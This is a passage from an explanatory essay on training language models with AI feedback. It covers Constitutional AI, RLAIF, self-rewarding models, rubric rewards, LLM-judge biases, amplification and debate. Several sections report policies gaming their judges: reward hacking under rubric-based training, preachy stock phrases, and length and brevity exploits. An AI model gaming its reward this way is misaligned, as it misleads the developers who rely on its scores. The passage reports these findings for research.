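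However, the comparison with human labels wasn't entirely fair. In these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from workers who hadn't been given that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model. Still, the developers could give the model new instructions by rewriting a few sentences, whereas they would have had to collect human labels again.

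Training for too long caused over-optimisation. The models became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Like the hotel passage that BLEURT rewarded, these phrases earned a good score in many contexts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement only by reading the answers. Making COMET more sensitive to wrong numbers, by contrast, had required retraining it.

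### RLAIF with an off-the-shelf judge

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it couldn't show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by training with each kind of label in otherwise similar pipelines. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, while the policy and the reward model both started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For summaries of Reddit posts, the procedure had five steps:

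1. Give the judge a post, two summaries and instructions, and have it explain which summary is better in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. Add the explanation to the prompt, ask for the preferred summary, and record the probabilities of "1" and "2".
3. Swap the two summaries, repeat the first two steps, and average the results.
4. Fit a reward model to the averaged labels.
5. Train the policy on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

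Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.70 and summary B 0.30 when A comes first, and 0.50 each when B comes first. Averaging the two results gives a label of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Averaging also softens some of the overconfident labels that written reasoning produces. For example, if the judge gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever summary comes first, the label is 0.50 for each.

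People then ranked the results. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between the two kinds of feedback weren't statistically significant. On a third task, people rated answers to difficult prompts as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of answers harmless for the model trained with AI feedback, 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline, and the advantage of AI feedback was significant. But the human labels used for RLHF came from Anthropic's earlier collection, so the result depends on the instructions those workers received and doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people in general.

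When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details and the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind test with 70 examples found no significant difference in quality. Training a reward model on human and AI labels together didn't improve on human labels alone. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

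### A judge that scores every answer

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. In direct RLAIF they removed the reward model and had the language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Another answer whose most likely rating is also 7 might score 6.8, a difference that a single rating would not show. The researchers then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

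For summaries, people preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF with the same small judge. When the two methods were compared head to head, people preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. But direct RLAIF takes more compute, because a language model has to score every answer the policy produces during training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF it labels a dataset once.

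For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (saved set of parameters), yet people preferred the trained policy to its starting version 66% of the time. Self-training had already raised the question of how a model can improve by learning from labels it could already produce. The model could probably recognise a helpful answer more reliably than it could write one, so training made its better answers more common. This doesn't require new knowledge, and it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model also misses when judging.

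### A judge that changes with the policy

In direct RLAIF the judge stays fixed while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both judge and policy, so training updated both together. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write a justification and a score out of 5 for answers that people had already ranked. They kept an evaluation only if its scores agreed with the human ranking, the same kind of filter that STaR applied to reasoning.

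Each round of training then worked as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The model trains on the pairs and becomes the judge for the next round.

The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss with the following quantity as the score:

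r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model at the start of the round. Training makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was at the start. RLHF's penalty for drift also contains the ratio π/π_ref.

GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 256 prompts. It rated the model trained with one round of self-rewarding above its predecessor in 55.5% of cases and below it in 11.7%, with the rest tied. The model from the second round won 47.7% of its comparisons with the first-round model and lost 12.5%. A small blind test rated by the researchers themselves also favored the later models.

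The model also became better at judging, but most of that improvement came from the judging examples, which had been filtered by human rankings. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added those examples, and then to 80.4% and 81.7% over the two rounds of self-rewarding. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expect the gains to level off, and they didn't test the models for safety.

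### Rubrics as rewards

A judge asked only for a score from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters. Many methods from 2025 and 2026 instead give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object. The difference is that a constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric adapts the standard to one prompt.

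Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each criterion was essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In one version the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is a criterion's weight and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a question about a child's fever has one criterion of each kind: the right dose, the warning signs, advice about fluids, and not recommending aspirin. An answer that omits only the warning signs gets (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.76. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

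The table compares policies trained with different rewards on 3,500 medical prompts. The scores are for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
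| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Reference answers are useful again here, after reward models had made them unnecessary. A model turns the reference answer into a rubric of criteria, so a good answer no longer has to resemble the reference in wording. These model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell a good answer from a damaged version of it, and small judges gained the most.

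GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models in the main experiments, so part of the gain could be metric interference. The policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where this is a minor concern, but the relative gain was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later measured how much a policy can exploit its judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, then had three leading models from different companies check the results. Among the criteria that a policy had newly satisfied according to its judge, the researchers counted those that all three checkers rejected.

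With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, inferring a statement the answer never made, or giving credit for mentioning the right topic. On HealthBench, the policy with the weak judge improved for 200 training steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy with the strong judge kept improving.

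Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answer was without the rubric. This estimates the divergence that context distillation minimises, with the rubric as the prompt. The smaller the difference, the more the policy behaves as if it had the rubric even when it doesn't. Within each run, the checkers' scores tended to rise as the difference shrank and fall as it grew (the correlation's magnitude was between 0.91 and 0.97), while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

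Training with the stronger judge did not solve every problem. Afterwards, judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without one preferred the model from before training. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. One would expect this from a checklist, because most criteria reward an answer for including something and few penalise it for adding something false or unnecessary. The judges on both sides were language models, so this doesn't prove that people would agree.

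Smaller experiments show a similar peak. In *Autorubric* (2026), a 50-step training run with 402 prompts and expert-written criteria cost about $12 in judging fees, and the policy scored best at step 25.

### Judges that reason first

Many newer judges write out an analysis before they give a score. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a judge that gives a reason and a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Principled Critique Tuning, in which the judge writes its own principles and a critique of the answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the judge to reach better verdicts.

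Such a judge can itself learn from other models' scores, as BLEURT did before it graded translations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each answer, and the median score for each criterion becomes the target for a smaller judge. That judge is then used to train a policy. The smaller judge is rewarded for its verdicts but not for its written reasoning, so it could reach a right verdict for a bad reason, as STaR's models did.

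Reading an answer carefully may not be enough to catch a false statement or a wrong calculation. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which has only 4 billion parameters, can run programs to check an answer. It also writes its criteria before seeing any answers, so that the criteria don't favour a particular answer.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it no longer trains conventional reward models. Rules and tests supply the reward for tasks whose answers are easy to check. For other tasks, the language model being trained grades the answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says that this takes only a small, varied set of human annotations and makes the scores more robust. The company trained specialist models with these rewards and then used on-policy distillation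 in place of a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge can be influenced by things unrelated to quality, and a policy in training will tend to exploit them. The effect of position is the easiest to measure. Lee and colleagues showed three judges of different sizes the same pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, in 18% of cases. The medium-sized judge did so in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest judge usually chose the summary shown first, while the other two nearly always chose the one shown second.

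Averaging the two orders helps, but it has a price. Suppose that summary A is better by g on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the judge adds b to whichever summary comes first. The averaged label for A is

½ · [sigmoid(g + b) + sigmoid(g − b)]

This average is above 0.5 whenever g is positive, so the better summary still gets the higher probability, but the bias moves the label closer to 0.5. With g = 1 and b = 3, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, and their average is 0.55. An unbiased judge would have given 0.73. Yuan and colleagues used a simpler remedy when they evaluated their models, counting a pair as a tie if GPT-4's judgment changed after the swap.

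Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better. Answers from Yuan and colleagues' models more than doubled in average length over two rounds of self-rewarding, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the win rates. People also tend to favor longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the trained policies wrote summaries averaging just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. The researchers fitted a model that predicts people's choices from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates for summaries of equal length. The estimated win rate over the baseline was 59% for AI feedback, down from 71%, and 61% for human feedback, down from 73%. This correction depends on how well the model fits, and it doesn't stop a policy from writing longer answers. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to the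 training loss that keeps lengths similar.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Yuan and colleagues tried two prompts that both asked for a score out of 5. One told the judge to add a point for each criterion the answer met, and the other described five levels of quality to choose from. The same model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the first prompt and 26.6% with the second. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the second prompt presumably produced many ties. As a precaution, *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a judge on examples designed to fool it, fixes the failures, and then leaves the judge unchanged while it is in use.

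A judge may also favour text that the same model wrote. In a 2023 study of LLM judges, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data too limited to show whether models favour their own answers. The usual remedy is to use judges from other model families, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their checks.

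That remedy isn't available when the policy judges its own answers during training. A general bias toward its own text would then make little difference, because all the answers it compares are its own. A preference for its most typical answers would matter more, since rewarding those would make the policy's answers less varied with each round.

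## What the developers of AI feedback drew on

AI feedback resembles distillation, self-training and learned metrics, but the resemblance doesn't show that its developers took the idea from any of them. The reasons they gave, the papers they cited, the words they used and the people they worked with are better evidence. This evidence suggests that Anthropic's version came mainly from research on AI safety. Google's version also drew on work in other fields that already used models as a source of rewards.

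### What Bai and colleagues cited

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI. They wanted to scale supervision, meaning to use AI to help people supervise AI with less but better human input. They also wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading questions, training goals that people could read, and a way to change those goals without collecting new labels.

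Bai and colleagues cite 26 works, the oldest from 2017. Most concern RLHF, safety testing or what language models can do when prompted. None is a standard paper on knowledge distillation or pseudo-labels, and none introduces a learned metric such as BLEURT. The closest is Huang and colleagues' work on training a model on the answers it gives most often, which Bai and colleagues mention briefly as recent work on self-supervision. They consider three papers on self-criticism and written feedback very similar to the first stage of their own method.

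The developers clearly knew about distillation. In "Constitutional AI", they write that RLHF "distills" human preferences into a preference model, and that their second stage does the same with a language model's interpretations of a set of principles. They also compare soft labels with hard ones. Several of them had introduced context distillation a year earlier, and their previous RLHF models started from context-distilled ones. They dropped that step for Constitutional AI because reinforcement learning improved the models much more than context distillation did.

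Researchers often don't cite the source of a technique that everybody in their field knows, so the missing citations are poor evidence that the method was developed independently. The citations that Bai and colleagues did include show which research they wanted readers to connect with theirs. For example, to explain why soft labels worked, they cite a study of how accurately language models can assess their own knowledge, rather than Hinton's work on soft labels. They call their method an extension of RLHF, and they cite two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and debate, for the aim of scaling supervision.

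### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) looked for a way to train models on tasks that people cannot do or judge. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's judgements of the designs may be far from the best possible, and it could take ten years to see how a design works out. But a person could split the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, and get help with those.

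The method repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to produce that final answer directly.

As the model improves, the person can use it to answer harder questions, and these questions and answers become training data. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. It then generates the first model's training data, which saves the person time.

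One of their tests shows how this can build up. A table gives the next position for each of up to 64 positions, and the task is to find the position reached after a given number of steps. The overseer can answer questions about two or three steps by looking up single steps. Once the model has learned to answer those questions, the overseer can answer a question about four steps by asking the model where two steps lead, then where two more lead from there. Each round roughly doubles the number of steps, so five levels of questions cover up to 63 steps.

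The model learned this task and four similar ones almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, whereas ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of examples. But the overseer in these tests was a short program, not a person, so the tests don't show whether people can split up difficult real questions this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

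The fourth step is a form of distillation in which the teacher is a person working with several copies of the student. AI safety researchers call the whole scheme "iterated distillation and amplification". Yet Christiano and colleagues don't cite Hinton either, which is another reason not to read much into a missing reference.

They compare their method most closely with Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, which learned to play board games. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a search program uses the network many times to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict the result of the search. The main difference is that a game's rules determine who won, whereas in amplification the standard of quality is only implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers. So this part of safety research had itself borrowed from ordinary machine learning. In an OpenAI post about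 the method, Christiano and Amodei add that it builds on their earlier work on human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues trained the model to copy the overseer's answers, but they expected that in many important applications developers would instead learn a reward function from the overseer and its AI helpers, then train the model to maximise it. This is quite close to the second stage of Constitutional AI, where a model applies a written principle and a reward model learns from its choices. However, Constitutional AI doesn't split questions into parts, and people take no part in the individual judgements of harm.

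### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human judge in a zero-sum game. Each copy gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

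Debate could help because the judge only has to follow one line of argument. Suppose a debater claims that there are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and the judge can add but can't check a hundred numbers. The debater must also say how many lie in each half, which is 15 up to 50 and 10 above. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about seven splits, the debaters disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

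Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge limited to polynomial time can check solutions to problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

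The result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters play perfectly. With real people, the method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They also worry that some arguments depend on concepts the judge can't understand, and that training a model to be convincing could be dangerous.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported an experiment in which the judge was a model, a classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. For debates in words, the paper suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates, to save human time. The idea of a machine judge was therefore already present, but the judge was meant to imitate particular human verdicts, as a reward model does.

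Irving and colleagues also cite ADEM, the early learned metric for chatbot replies, but only to support the statement that even evaluating dialogue is difficult. They knew of the paper, but the citation doesn't show that they used its method.

Bai and colleagues mention amplification and debate in only one sentence of the Constitutional AI paper, and their method doesn't break questions into subquestions or have models debate each other. Its main similarity to those proposals is the aim of supervising systems that people can't easily supervise alone.

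The personal connections are stronger. Dario Amodei co-wrote both proposals, as well as the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues thank Paul Christiano for discussions and credit the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Askell and Bai were also first and second authors on the paper that introduced context distillation, so the team had direct experience of both lines of work. The aim probably came from safety research and most of the methods from RLHF.

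### Language models as reward functions

Other researchers arrived at similar methods while working on different problems. In reinforcement learning, reward design means writing a reward that captures what somebody wants, which is hard for a goal such as "negotiate in a versatile way". *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to supply the reward instead. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's description or examples of the desired behavior, a record of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this was what the user wanted. A program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

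In one test, two players negotiated over books, hats and balls. The researchers gave GPT-3 three examples of a negotiating style, each with a short explanation, and used it to reward agents during training. Its rewards were right 90% of the time on average, and the agents negotiated in the intended style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward. When the rewards came from a small model trained on the same three examples, without the explanations, agents negotiated in the intended style only 33% of the time. The small model would have needed hundreds more examples to give rewards as accurately as GPT-3.

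Kwon and colleagues say they introduce the idea of using a large language model as a proxy reward function. They cite RLHF, but not Constitutional AI, amplification, debate, distillation or learned metrics. Lee and colleagues' conference slides credit Bai and colleagues with introducing RLAIF. The two claims are compatible, because Kwon's team used the model's evaluation directly as a reward, while Bai's team trained a reward model on a model's comparisons. Lee and colleagues date Kwon's paper to 2022, the year of *Constitutional AI*, so the two teams may well have worked independently.

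### From entailment scores to AI feedback

Summarisation researchers had a more direct route to AI feedback, since they had used classifiers as rewards for years. Besides Pasunuru and Bansal's system, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes another from 2018 that used an entailment score as its reward. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used this idea with much larger models in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, presenting it as a way to use automatic metrics for factual consistency during training.

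Their classifier had 11 billion parameters. It read an article and a summary, then wrote "1" if the article supported the summary and "0" if it didn't. The reward was the logarithm of the probability of "1", combined with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model:

r = (1 − α) · log P("1" | article, summary) + α · log[π_SL(summary | article) / π(summary | article)]

Here π is the policy, π_SL is the supervised model it started from, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike Pasunuru and Bansal's reward, this one doesn't need a reference summary.

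People then answered yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 news articles, with three raters for each summary:

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Trained on entailment, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| References | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The references did badly because each was the opening sentence of a BBC article and often contained facts missing from the rest of the article. A model trained to imitate them also learned to add unsupported facts. This is a good reason to score summaries against the article, although the classifier accepted far too many of the trained model's summaries, about 95% on the full test set. A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by writing summaries about half as long as the references.

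RLAIF differs only slightly from this method. Lee and colleagues also used a language model's probabilities, but their judge had no special training for the task. Roit and colleagues cite *Constitutional AI*, but only in a list of papers that apply reinforcement learning to text, so the citation is weak evidence of influence.

Lee and colleagues say more explicitly that work by Roit, Kwon and others on rewards from language models inspired them to ask whether such models could replace people in collecting preferences. They also discuss self-training and the early translation and summarisation systems that used automatic metrics as rewards. They describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, but don't cite a source for the idea. Unlike Anthropic, they start from the need for high-quality human labels, which they present as an obstacle to using RLHF at scale. To support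 using a model instead, they cite studies of how well ChatGPT and GPT-3 label text.

Lee and colleagues' later experiment with direct RLAIF resembles Kwon's method even more closely. Kwon and colleagues had suggested replacing their yes-or-no reward with one based on the probabilities of the model's words. Direct RLAIF computes its scores this way, though Lee and colleagues don't say they got this detail from Kwon.

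### People who worked in more than one field

The overlap in contributors supports the connection with entailment rewards. Johan Ferret co-wrote both Google papers, and Lee and colleagues thank 11 people for building their reinforcement learning software, including eight of Roit's co-authors. At least three of Roit's co-authors, Nino Vieillard, Piotr Stanczyk and Sabela Ramos, also worked on the 2023 paper that introduced on-policy distillation for language models. An overlapping group at Google was therefore working on distillation, model-based rewards and AI feedback at about the same time.

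Learned metrics and RLHF also had a researcher in common, Ryan Lowe. In 2017 he helped develop ADEM and co-wrote a paper on reinforcement learning for predicting sequences. He later worked on OpenAI's summarisation experiments with Stiennon and on InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues cite both projects, so ideas from research on metrics could have reached AI feedback through RLHF even though nobody cited the metrics themselves. Lowe's career doesn't show that they did, but it suggests that the low citation rate Gehrmann found between metrics and reward models understates the contact between the two fields.

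### Why the method appeared when it did

Nathan Lambert, who also wrote the RLHF textbook, puts more weight on models' capabilities. In *RLAIF needs a rebrand*, a blog post from spring 2023, he argued that RLAIF's success showed how quickly language models had improved. He thought they had become good enough to bring new methods into applied work, when one might have expected this to take a long-term research project.

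He described RLAIF as a descendant of RLHF and called the AI judge "just another learned function". He therefore proposed a broader name, reinforcement learning from computational feedback, for training on any computed measure of success. His examples included a sentiment classifier and software tests. BLEURT and entailment scores would also fit this definition. He was recommending a way to think about the method, however, and did not report where Bai and colleagues got the idea.

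Before using a model as a judge, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. The best models already got well over 90% of an earlier set of 221 comparisons right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Larger models did better, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. Based on this trend, the researchers expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to rival preference models trained on human feedback, which helped persuade them to try AI feedback.

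In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on training language models, Lambert puts the threshold later, at models of GPT-4's class. But he also describes Constitutional AI, which came out before GPT-4, as the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data for RLHF. Both claims may be right, since Bai and colleagues needed AI labels only for harmlessness, while other developers may have needed a judge that worked on many kinds of task.

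The lecture covers distillation, AI feedback and rubrics together as different uses of synthetic data. That is how one prominent teacher organises the subject in 2026, when many developers combine these methods. It is weaker evidence of how developers saw these methods in 2022, when Bai and colleagues presented their work as a way to supervise AI and mentioned distillation only in passing.

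## Which parts of AI feedback were new

The table lists answers to the four questions from the opening section for the typical form of each practice, because the history of AI feedback doesn't show how much of it was new.

| Question | Distillation | Self-training | Learned metrics | RLHF | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the standard of quality come from? | A teacher model | A few human labels, then the model's own guesses | Human ratings, often with a reference | Human comparisons | Written instructions, as a language model applies them |
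| What records the standard? | The teacher's outputs | Labels and pseudo-labels | Thousands of ratings | Tens of thousands of comparisons | A few sentences or a rubric |
| Does the model that labels or scores need training on the task? | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| What is the main purpose? | Cheaper models | Fewer human labels | Quicker evaluation | Goals that nobody can write as a formula | Fewer human labels, and supervision of models that people can't easily judge |

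The table leaves out the mechanics of training, because AI feedback took nearly all of those from RLHF.

### How much of the gain is distillation

By 2022, researchers had tried nearly every part of the RLAIF pipeline. For example, Ziegler and colleagues had fitted a reward model to a classifier's choices, and soft labels came from distillation. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the improvement developers credited to AI feedback was distillation.

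Developers of open models often fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on GPT-4's choices between answers. The second stage helped, but it was also the first to use a model as good as GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers instead.

They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways:

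- **Fine-tuning alone.** The model trains on a teacher's answers to all the prompts.
- **AI feedback.** The model trains on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the rest, a critic chooses between the teacher's answer and the fine-tuned model's own, and the model trains on these choices with DPO.

The teacher was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, and the critic was GPT-4 or Claude. The critic also graded each model by comparing its answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

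With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback raised the win rates of most base models substantially, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained only to imitate the critic's own answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, its feedback added little or nothing.

This is surprising because the test should have favoured AI feedback. The same critic, with the same prompt, made the training choices and graded the results, so the models had trained on the grader's preferences.

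Sharma and colleagues think the main reason is that a model can only learn from the answers it sees. With the usual penalty for drift, the best policy for a reward r is

π(a) ∝ π_s(a) · exp(r(a) / β)

where π_s(a) is the probability that the student gave answer a before this training. Suppose it gave an ordinary answer a probability of 0.5 and an excellent one 0.001, and the excellent answer's reward is higher by 0.3. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the excellent answer's relative probability by e³, or about 20, and it is still 25 times less likely than the ordinary one. With β = 0.03 the factor would be about 22,000, but a policy that follows the reward so closely also exploits its errors.

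In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher earned a higher average reward than learning from comparisons of the student's own answers, even though the comparisons contained no mistakes.

Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They swapped the training data of two models, so that each learned from choices between answers the other wrote. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B's win rate rose only from 45.0% with its own answers to 47.6% with Mistral's. If poor answers had been the main obstacle, Llama should have gained more from the swap. Some base models may respond less to this kind of training.

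The study also raises the question of why AI feedback uses comparisons at all. RLHF relies on them partly because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. For a language model, comparing can take more compute than writing, since it has to process two answers along with the prompt. Sharma and colleagues suspect that RLHF beats fine-tuning on human answers because people who write answers in bulk produce worse ones than they would pick in a comparison, but this reason doesn't apply to answers written by GPT-4.

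The results are limited to general instruction following, not harmlessness, and rely entirely on grading by language models. Most of the experiments used DPO. In a small check with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, AI feedback added at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. The researchers think this may reflect their limited computing budget. They don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, and they expect AI feedback to be useful when the answers being compared are varied enough and the judgements are good.

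The study also doesn't cover judges that are no stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues improved a dialogue model using the same model as the judge. There was no stronger teacher to copy, and fine-tuning the model on its own unselected answers would hardly have improved it, so the gain must have come from the judging.

### A standard written in words

Bai and colleagues could try to make their models less preachy by rewriting some principles instead of collecting new labels, which distillation also doesn't explain. Context distillation is the closest older practice, since it also uses a written prompt to set the model's behavior. But it requires a model that can already write good answers when given the prompt, whereas AI feedback only requires a judge that can recognise them.

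In translation, for example, He et al. had to add a separate rule to stop their system from translating into the wrong language. *SSR-Zero* instead prompts its judge to give a score of zero to any translation that is in the wrong language, contains irrelevant content or offers several versions.

A judge that works from instructions can also serve many tasks. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large for three, changing only the prompt, and measured how often it agreed with human choices. They also trained small reward models on human comparisons, one for each task:

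| Task | PaLM 2 Large with its best prompt | Small reward model trained on human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. The columns come from different test pairs, so small differences between them mean little, but the judge came close to the reward models on two tasks without any training on those tasks. Each reward model had been trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

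The wording of the prompt affected agreement only slightly. For summaries, a bare question about which was better gave 76.1% agreement, and detailed instructions like those given to human raters gave 77.4%. For helpful dialogue, the detailed instructions did slightly worse than the bare question. Having the judge give its reasons first added 1.2 to 1.4 points with the bare question and at most 0.6 with the detailed instructions. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt reduced agreement to 69.8%.

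Most of the judge's standard seems to have come from its training, with the instructions only adjusting it. This weakens the claim that developers can read the standard in the prompt. However, these tasks called for ordinary ideas of a good summary or a helpful reply, which a language model probably already has. Instructions should matter more when someone wants something unusual.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) had native speakers rate translations in five languages, each written to follow an instruction about its audience and purpose. Gemini 3 Flash also rated the translations, and it was given the source and the instruction. Its quality ratings correlated with the human ratings at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The correlations for COMET and chrF++, which counts shared letters and words, were between 0.27 and 0.62. COMET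 has no input for an instruction about the audience, and adding one would probably require new training data. Gemini is also a much newer and larger model, so the instruction may explain only part of the difference.

### A new idea or an old one that became possible

Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. PaLM 2 Extra-Small matched the human preference on 62.7% of summary pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 73.8% and PaLM 2 Large on 78.0%. Stiennon and colleagues had estimated that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset.

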